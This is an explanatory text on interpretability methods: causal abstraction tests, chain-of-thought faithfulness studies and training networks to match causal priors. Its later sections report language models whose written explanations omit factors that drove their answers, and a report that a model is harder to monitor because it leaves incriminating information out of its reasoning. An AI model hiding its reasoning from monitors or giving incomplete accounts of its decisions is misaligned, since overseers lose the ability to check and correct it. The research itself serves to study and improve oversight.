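This version of the method looks for each variable in its own set of neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both true, where true is 1 and false is 0:

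- h₁ = 0.94 × x₁ − 0.34 × x₂
- h₂ = 0.34 × x₁ + 0.94 × x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which means "true" if it is positive

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we hypothesise that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. Then, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should change the answer to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the output is −0.26, or "false", and the hypothesis fails.

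The test fails only because the researcher looked at individual neurons. The two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If the researcher replaces the first coordinate and rotates the result forward, the output is 0.08, which means "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation in a large layer. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. A computer then adjusts the rotation little by little until interventions on the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The network itself stays fixed. (Adjusting the network instead would build the hypothesised steps into it rather than test for them.)

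In the main experiment, a small network received four objects, w, x, y and z, and had to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, the IIA was:

| What the algorithm stores before the final step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, best match found among sets of neurons |
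| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. The first algorithm matched perfectly in layer 1, and still scored 0.97 with only two coordinates per variable. A search over sets of whole neurons would have missed this match. The third algorithm failed everywhere. Geiger and colleagues also tried to split the coordinates for "the first pair matches" to find a part that stored the first object, but this scored only 0.51. They conclude that the network stores the relation rather than the objects. The scores come from the same data used to find the rotation, which makes them somewhat less convincing.

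Their second experiment shows why it matters to try splitting a variable. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word. For example, "talking to someone in a taxi" implies "talking to someone in a car", but "not playing sitars" doesn't imply "not playing instruments". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentence contains a negation. It reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" split almost perfectly, at 0.98, into one part for each word. So BERT stored the two words there, not the relation between them. A rival algorithm that stores only the first word scored 0.96, so the test barely separated the hypotheses.

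Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. IIA was no better than chance in small networks, but it rose when the layers were far larger than the 16-number input. They see this experiment as a check that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. It could equally be a warning, because the rise in IIA shows that DAS can find usable structure in a network that has learned nothing.

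### A map that does the work itself

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when the map can be any function that loses no information. It proves that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network for that task, as far as interchange interventions can tell, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
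- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The paper defends these assumptions as reasonable in practice. For example, it proves that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the standard design for language models, when their weights are random and one ignores rounding error.

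The addition example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the map describes a layer using two new coordinates, A and B, and assigns A to the intermediate sum. Because each input produces a different internal state, the map can make each coordinate a label for the whole input. For example, A and B are both 123 on (1, 2, 3) and both 459 on (4, 5, 9).

An interchange intervention copies A from the source, so the coordinates become A = 459 and B = 123. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activations the map should turn it back into. One map can therefore turn it into activations that make the network output 12, as the x + y hypothesis predicts, while another can turn it into activations that lead to 15, as the y + z hypothesis predicts. Either map contains the answer for every pair of base and source, like a lookup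 table, and the network only outputs it.

The argument still works with infinitely many inputs because there are more real numbers than inputs. There are always labels left for the map to use, and unused activations that lead to the right output.

The paper calls the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing any map makes the test meaningless, but allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always do so. Using a map to find the algorithm's variables therefore requires its own causal prior about how networks store information.

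Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an early view that a physical system implements a computation if its states can stand for the computation's states and change in the same order. Critics argued that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Requiring a match under interventions is stricter, but the same paper uses the equality task with four binary inputs to show how a change of variables can still introduce steps.

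The circuit computes the whole answer, D₂, directly from the four inputs and outputs it. It also records whether the first pair matches, D₁, but never uses this record. Now define two new variables:

- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the output is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. In these variables, the circuit seems to check each pair and then compare the results. Interventions are consistent with this description. For example, if both pairs match, all the variables are 1. Changing B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 makes D₁ = 0, and D₂ must then also become 0, so the output changes. But D₁ has no effect on the output in the original circuit. The output changed only because setting B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed also changes D₂.

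### Untrained language models that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore also reports experiments, including some on networks that can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem.

The language models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In their task, indirect object identification, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. If the researchers copy this variable's value from a text where the giver was mentioned first, the model should continue with "Kristi" instead.

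A flexible map gave an IIA of 100% for models of every size with random weights. These models cannot produce sensible text or work out who received the mango. The two smallest models never learned the task even with training, but the algorithm could still be matched to them with lower accuracy.

Training did reduce how flexible the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. Maps of one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on, and linear maps came close to that only once training had finished. This suggests that training does create some of the structure that the algorithm describes.

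Flexible maps also made the results on the equality task harder to interpret. Linear maps had placed the match in layer 1, but a flexible map found it almost equally well in all three layers. On an untrained network, the most flexible map scored over 80%. However, the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. The researchers think the map they trained was too small to find a match. So a flexible map can still fail, but the failure may be due to the map's limitations rather than the network.

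### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues show that the problem arises even without exotic maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network is small enough that they could check possible explanations one by one, which they did in two ways.

The first method starts with the network. Researchers remove some neurons and connections and check whether the remaining part, called a circuit, still computes XOR by itself. They then try to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

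The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that pass the interchange test. XOR has 56 algorithms, counting only formulas of limited depth and leaving out trivial variants. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. The researchers tested only two of the 56 and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

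When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A circuit can contain a smaller circuit that also works, and redundant neurons may carry out the same step in two places. XOR also has only four basic inputs, compared with a million for the addition task, so few interventions could distinguish one algorithm from another. In line with this, the counts fell when a network had to compute several logic gates (up to four) at once.

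Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on a harder task. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. It is impossible to list all the explanations of a large language model, so nobody knows how many there are.

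### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations. The theorem then no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model, this restriction separated the trained network from the untrained one. The restriction also rules out the change of variables in the equality circuit, because no linear function of D₁ and D₂ can compute whether they are equal.

Allowing only linear maps may lead a researcher to reject a correct hypothesis, because a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found that linear maps sometimes achieved an IIA above the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

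Linear maps can also connect things that the network keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the network. Gender therefore can't affect the verb. With invented numbers, the relevant activations might be:

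- g, the added neuron, which is −1 for the man and +1 for the woman
- n, which makes the verb "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative, and which is −0.5 in both sentences

A rotation by 45 degrees produces a coordinate that combines g and n equally. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises both g and n by 1. Now n is +0.5, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". A researcher could conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

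This hypothesis is easy to show to be false, since it also predicts "The woman next to the counter are", which the model never produces without intervention. But a false hypothesis that matches the model's outputs on all ordinary inputs would pass that check. Sutter and colleagues call such false findings parasite features. They report that DAS finds them in trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

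An earlier dispute concerned a similar illusion, in which an intervention works by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Defenders of DAS, including Geiger and Icard, replied that this isn't necessarily a problem, because the explanation can still be used to predict and control the output. That reply is reasonable if the goal is to control the verb, but it doesn't help explain how the model chooses the verb without an intervention.

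One could look for a parasite by holding the suspicious activations constant on ordinary inputs. In the example, fixing g at zero changes nothing, which shows that the model doesn't use it. But in real models, no neuron is known to be useless, and a direction that carries gender probably has other uses, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that even defining when two directions in a network operate independently is difficult.

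### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. A good abstraction should predict what happens in cases the researcher did not use to find it, which a lookup table can't do.

The experiments on untrained language models partly support this view. The 100% scores came from texts the researchers had kept out of training, but those texts used familiar names. When the test texts contained only new names, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned to make the model produce particular names rather than a general way to change who receives the object. So the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the hypothesis. For the addition network, one could find the map using only digits from 0 to 6 and test it on sums that include 7, 8 and 9.

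This is probably the most useful reply because it tests the map without assuming how networks store information, but it leaves three gaps. The map may score low on new inputs because it had too little data to learn from, even if the hypothesis is right. Some tasks, such as XOR, have no new inputs to try. A parasite feature can also generalise well, because the added gender neuron would respond to new sentences about men and women just as it did to the old ones.

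### Preferring simpler explanations

Another option is to accept the explanation that needs the simplest map. This fits the finding that trained models need simpler maps than untrained ones. But nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that researchers never settled the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations.

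Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy avoids part of this difficulty. If the same kind of map gets a high IIA on the trained network but only chance-level IIA on the untrained one, the map alone can't explain the high score. The comparison still doesn't show which of several algorithms the trained network follows, since more than one may pass this test.

Simplicity doesn't settle that either. In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the smallest circuits. They also ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. Training may well leave a network with more steps than it needs.

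Their alternative is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and, if it leaves out a neuron, to show that the neuron makes no difference. This would rule out explanations that succeed by ignoring much of what the network does, but it might also rule out every explanation simple enough for a person to understand.

### Accepting several explanations

The remaining reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are built on different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. If two algorithms both predict how a network responds to interventions, an engineer who wants to change its output can use whichever is more convenient.

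This works for prediction or control, provided the explanation has passed tests on the kind of input the engineer cares about, but it works less well for finding out what the network actually did. The two hypothetical banks that refused Alice approved exactly the same applicants, but one refused her because she was a woman and the other because of her credit. If a network made the decision and both sequences of steps matched it perfectly, Alice could not use the interchange test to find out which reason was the real one.

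A researcher who reports a perfect IIA should therefore also report which rival algorithms failed, how flexible the map was, how an untrained network scored and whether the map worked on new kinds of input. Failed rivals are particularly informative. The test on the equality network provides some evidence for the hypothesised algorithm because the rival that stores the first object scored no better than guessing. In the BERT experiment, the rival scored 0.96, so the perfect score there is much weaker evidence.

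## Checking a language model's written reasoning against its behaviour

Language models can write out their steps in text that researchers call a chain of thought, so a reader may see no need to look for those steps in the activations. For example, a model asked to add 625,126 and 542,611 writes out the addition column by column and then gives 1,167,737. The text resembles a person thinking aloud, and readers tend to assume that the question led to the reasoning, which led to the answer.

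That assumption is a causal prior about the model's steps. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, draw it as a causal graph and compare it with rivals. The rivals are possible because each word a language model writes can depend on everything before it, so the answer can depend on the question directly. Two interventions separate the graphs:

| Causal graph | Alter the reasoning, keep the question | Alter the question, keep the reasoning |
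| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain: question → reasoning → answer | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Answer first: question → answer and question → reasoning | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Both paths: the chain plus question → answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |

Under the answer-first graph, the model works out its answer without using the text, which only justifies it.

### Altering the reasoning

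Bao and colleagues replaced numbers in a model's reasoning with random ones and recorded how often it still gave the right answer. In a separate test, they kept the reasoning as it was and added a hint to the instructions, such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Some of the results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Task | Correct with nothing altered | Correct with errors in the reasoning | Correct with a wrong hint |
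| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| Word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0% | 41.2% |

The word problems fit the chain, and addition fits the answer-first graph. For multiplication, the drop after the hint was not statistically significant. But when the researchers supplied perfect reasoning, the hint lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.8%, so they concluded that both paths operate.

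The researchers tested four models on six tasks and classified four of the 24 combinations as chains, five as answer-first and ten as both. In the other five, neither intervention had a significant effect. For our purposes, these five probably belong with the answer-first cases, because the researchers changed the instructions around each question but not the question itself, which could still have determined the answer directly.

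Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the tests to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. The chain fitted 63% of the combinations for these models, compared with 30% for ordinary language models. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because the chain fitted models trained this way on five of six tasks, compared with three for models that had only learned to imitate another model's reasoning.

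The labels aren't very stable. Four of the older models appear in both papers with the same six tasks, and seven of the 24 labels differ. GPT-4's label on word problems, for example, changed from a chain to no effect of either kind. The prompts and model versions may have differed, and the labels also depend on statistical significance. A drop of 1.8 percentage points counted as an effect for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 500 addition problems, but a drop of 4.9 points did not for GPT-4 on 204 logic problems.

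The result of changing a step also depends on what happens to the text after it. Suppose a model computes (12 + 7) × 3 by writing "12 + 7 = 19" and then "19 × 3 = 57", and we change the 19 in the first step to 20. If we keep the second step, the model will probably still answer 57, even if it had relied on the first step to write the second. If we let it rewrite the second step, it should answer 60. *Project Ariadne* (2026) regenerates the later steps and writes the intervention as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where sₖ is step k. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead cuts off everything after the altered step, so the model answers from what remains.

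Corrupting part of a model's reasoning while keeping the text that follows measures only that part's direct effect on the answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking, then a shorter list of steps, then the answer. When Fu and colleagues corrupted the thinking and kept the steps, its accuracy on multiplication fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. When they corrupted the steps, accuracy fell to 65.2%. The thinking may still have affected the answer by determining the steps.

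### A planted argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, test whether a model responds coherently to a flawed argument. They had OpenAI's o3 model write arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 problems, ranging from mathematics and code to legal decisions. They placed each argument at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to meet two conditions:

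- Its reasoning and answer agree with each other, both with and without the planted argument, unless it explicitly identifies a reason for changing its position.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

The 12 open models tested failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the written reasoning and the answer did not agree. Failures were especially common in mathematics and code. Larger models were not reliably more faithful, and adding reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from examples sometimes made it less faithful.

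Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped, which seems to contradict this result, but their test penalises different behaviour. A model fails the test in *RFEval* if it corrects a planted mistake without saying so, even if its answer is right, and training that rewards only right answers does not reward it for mentioning the correction. Fu and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell after they damaged the reasoning steps, whether or not the text and answer agreed.

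Taken literally, the second condition also fails a model that points out the planted mistake and returns to its original answer, as a careful person would, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% is therefore better read as a failure rate on this test than as the share of reasoning that misrepresents how models work.

Outsiders can't easily run the test on closed models, because providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. Han and colleagues tried pasting the argument into a conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had written.

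### What altered reasoning leaves open

If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used its reasoning. It could have detected the error and recomputed the answer from the question, just as the bank would have approved Dana on her savings if her income had been low. If the answer changes, the text can affect it, but the text may still leave out other things that affected it. For example, a job candidate's gender could lead a model to write a particular argument about the candidate's skills, and the model could then base its answer on that argument.

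Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before its reasoning began. They trained linear probes on activations at the last position before the chain of thought. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and did so considerably more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

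This is good evidence that the models often lean towards an answer before they write anything. But the written reasoning may still affect the answer, because a model pushed towards a different answer may write different reasoning and then follow it. To tell whether the push changes the answer directly or through the reasoning, one would have to push the activations while keeping the original reasoning in place.

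### Altering the question

The other kind of test changes something in the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personal traits and age, but never gender.

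This method needs no access to the model's activations or control over its reasoning, so it works on closed models. It can show that an explanation left out something important, as it did here. But it tests only the factors that somebody thinks to change, and editing one factor may accidentally change another. Even a factor that the model mentions may not have affected the answer in the way described.

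Researchers can also add a cue that they expect to influence the model. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), such cues changed the answers to 35% of questions from a general knowledge exam given to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. These cues give a clear test of whether the model's reasoning reveals an influence. The paper warns that they don't represent a specific real-world threat, so a model that reveals them may not reveal influences that matter more.

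### Walk the Talk, step by step

Matton and colleagues turned the nursing test into a general method:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and assigns each to a broader category.
2. GPT-4o writes altered questions that remove a concept or change its value, while keeping everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and altered questions 50 times each, with an explanation every time.
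4. A statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these rates. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly.

The effect in step 4 is a concept effect on the distribution of answers:

effect = Σ P_new(y) × ln[P_new(y) / P_old(y)]

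The sum runs over the possible answers y. P_old gives their probabilities for the original question and P_new for the altered one. If there are several alterations, the method averages their effects. In the nursing example, gender's mention rate was zero. The chance of choosing the first candidate went from 26% to 70%, so the effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

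Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of each effect, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together. It assumes that concepts in the same category tend to have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender matters in several hiring questions, for example, the model predicts that it will matter in the next one too. The researchers used a second hierarchical model for the correlations, because a question with only three or four concepts provides too little data to estimate its correlation reliably by itself.

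One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. "Undetermined" is one of the options. The results were:

| | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 mention rate | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o mention rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
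| Their tasks | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models almost always chose "undetermined", and their explanations usually attributed this to ambiguity in the tasks. But when the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to avoid judging people by social group, and that the models' explanations left out this influence.

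GPT-3.5 got a fairly high score even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. A correlation can hide a serious omission if mentions of the other concepts closely match their effects. For GPT-4o, the figures in the table have a correlation of −0.50, but the hierarchical model moved this to −0.34 because results on the other questions suggested greater faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score shows how much the second hierarchical model can matter. All three of its effects round to 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate, yet its score was 0.45, with a 90% credible interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

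The researchers tested the three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Score on social bias (90% interval) | Score on medicine (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

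GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. The patterns in individual questions are more informative than the ranking. In one medical case, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

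The method assumes that each concept can change without changing the others, and that altering one at a time shows its influence on the answer. In medicine, several findings may each be enough for a diagnosis. Removing one would then leave the answer unchanged, and an explanation that correctly cited them all would seem unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts can make the method fail and suggest altering several at once.

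### Models with known reasons

All these tests have to estimate what really influenced the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training 720 small language models to follow rules the researchers had chosen. Each model saw ten facts about a case, such as a car for sale, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to state their true reasons. Another third learned to confidently give reasons based on facts the rule didn't use, and the rest weren't trained to give reasons.

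GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote down what it took to be the rule. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new cases. The predictions matched the model's decisions at these rates:

| Information besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
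| RelP, which estimates each fact's influence from the network's internals | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps pathways inside the network | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

True reasons improved the accuracy of the predictions by nearly nine percentage points, more than any method based on the network's internals. False reasons reduced it by about two points. The harm was probably limited because GPT-5.1 could compare the reasons with ten decisions, which a person who sees only one decision can't do.

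RelP helped in all three groups, but a simple program did nearly as well on the models with false reasons. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a vote among them, which gave 78.5% without access to the network. The program assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree, and this helped about as much as looking inside the network. Researchers can't count on having such a good prior for an ordinary language model, and its reasons won't usually come from ten clearly labelled facts.

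*Pando* also separates two meanings of faithfulness: whether written reasoning is accurate, and whether it helped to produce the answer. Its models give their answer first and their reasons afterwards, so the reasons can't have caused the answer and altering them wouldn't change it. True reasons still describe the rule and help to predict new decisions. Reasoning can also help to produce an answer and still omit something important, as in the example of the job candidate's gender. Someone who wants to predict a model's decisions needs its written reasoning to be accurate. Someone who wants to catch a plan before the model carries it out also benefits if the model can't carry out the plan without writing it down.

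### Reasoning in hidden states

Catching plans by reading a model's written reasoning may become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared Astra's reported looped design would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning is completely opaque.

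Some experimental models replace written steps with hidden thoughts, which are internal states that the model feeds back into itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* examines two of them, Coconut and CODI, built on the small GPT-2 model. Earlier researchers decoded Coconut's hidden thoughts during a task that requires following links through a network of facts. They found what looked like a search, in which the model seemed to consider several routes at first and gradually settle on the correct one. But the same pattern appeared in a comparison model without this feedback.

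The researchers then removed the hidden thoughts altogether:

| Model | Following links: with thoughts | Following links: without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Arithmetic: without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's apparent search therefore contributed almost nothing to its accuracy at following links, while its hidden thoughts were essential for arithmetic. With the altered training schedule, Coconut became better at arithmetic without them, but they still influenced its answers, often for the worse. In another test, a kind of interchange intervention, the researchers gave each model a different question but restored the hidden thoughts it had produced for the original one. On arithmetic, this moved the output of all three models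 back towards the original answer.

The paper concludes that the influence of hidden thoughts is a matter of degree. Nobody can read them as text, and for a closed model only the developer can remove or replace them, so outsiders can only alter the question.

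## Training a model to follow the assumed structure

Outsiders can change only the inputs to a closed model, but its developers can also change the model itself. They can train it so that a person's causal account is true of it, rather than checking afterwards whether the account fits. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three places where human knowledge can enter: the explanation method, the model's training, and a loop in which people learn something from an explanation and feed it back into the training. Causal Shapley values, for example, use human knowledge in the explanation method.

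### Penalising the wrong effect

One approach is to penalise a network when an input has a different effect from the one an expert expects. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, call their version CREDO. It trains a network to minimise:

prediction error + λ × average of max(0, Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ − gᵢ′(xᵢ)| − ε)

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the network's output with respect to feature i, and gᵢ′ is the slope of the curve the expert expects for that feature. The sum covers only the features the expert has a belief about, and the average is over the training cases. The developer chooses the tolerance ε and the weight λ.

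Suppose a network for the invented bicycle city has learned 500 + 200 × temperature, and an expert says that an extra degree adds only 100 rentals within a season. Halving the slope removes the penalty but worsens the predictions, unless the network also starts to use the season. Training therefore moves it towards the true equation, 1,000 + 100 × temperature + 2,000 × season. With plenty of varied data, ordinary training should learn this equation too, so the expert helps most when the records are few or one-sided. For example, Kancheti and colleagues imagine records of only active runners, who eat a lot and stay slim. A network trained on these records could learn that eating more lowers a person's body mass index.

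The expert can also state a total effect. In the network above, going from winter to summer adds 200 × 10 = 2,000 rentals, all through temperature. In the city it adds 2,000 directly and 100 × 10 = 1,000 through temperature, for a total of 3,000. To penalise the difference between these totals, CREDO needs the part of the causal graph that shows which features the season affects, and someone must supply it. Without it, CREDO can only enforce direct effects.

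In one experiment, the researchers simulated data on grape growing and trained networks to predict whether the yield would be above average. They took the priors from the equations behind the simulation. Acid lowers the yield, while potassium and polyphenols affect it only through other variables. The table shows how far the learned effects were from the true ones:

| | Direct effect, ordinary training | Direct effect, CREDO | Total effect, ordinary training | Total effect, CREDO |
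| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potassium | 0.216 | 0.000 | 0.303 | 0.016 |
| Polyphenols | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.008 |
| Acid | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy of the network | 82.95% | 82.60% | 82.95% | 82.10% |

The networks learned the intended effects with a drop in performance of less than one percentage point. The drop was larger on some real data, such as 2.9 points for Boston house prices. The true effects in real data are unknown, so a close match shows only that the network learned what the expert assumed.

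Tests on inputs unlike the training data give better evidence that a prior is useful. When Kancheti and colleagues added heavy noise to data about cars, a network trained with CREDO classified fuel economy correctly 79.74% of the time, compared with 68.35% for an ordinary network. With light noise, the ordinary network did slightly better.

### Letting a person correct the explanation

An expert may find it easier to correct a wrong explanation than to state all her beliefs in advance. In explanatory interactive learning, a user sees a prediction with its explanation and marks anything that should not have counted, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. The developer then retrains the model with a penalty on the output's slope with respect to the marked inputs. Ross and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2017, and Kancheti and colleagues note that CREDO reduces to that penalty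 when the expected effect is zero.

Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, use a causal graph as the explanation:

1. Train a network to predict every variable, including the outcome, from the others. The objective combines the prediction errors with penalties for cycles and for unnecessary connections.
2. Draw an arrow between two variables in whichever direction has the larger input weights.
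3. Show the graph to an expert, who removes the arrows she considers wrong.
4. Set the weights for those arrows to zero, retrain, and repeat until she has no more objections.

A zero weight is stronger than a penalty because it guarantees that the network does not directly use that input. The remaining arrows are less certain. The method infers them from the first layer only, and later layers may discard or cancel an input's contribution.

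Russo and Toni tested the method on real and simulated tables of data. In the best cases, they report predictive performance 2.4 times that of other regularised networks and input layers seven times smaller. These results show that removing arrows can improve predictions as well as simplify a network.

### Building an algorithm into the activations

CREDO constrains how inputs affect the output. Interchange intervention training constrains the steps in between. In the addition example, the hypothesis that a location stores x + y predicted an output of 12 after the interchange, and a test would count any other output as a failure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, instead treat 12 as the correct answer and adjust the weights towards it. They minimise:

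Σ loss(network's output after the interchange, algorithm's output after the same interchange)

Researchers sum this loss over pairs of base and source inputs and add the result to the ordinary training objective. They choose each variable's location in the network beforehand. Zero loss on every pair guarantees that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

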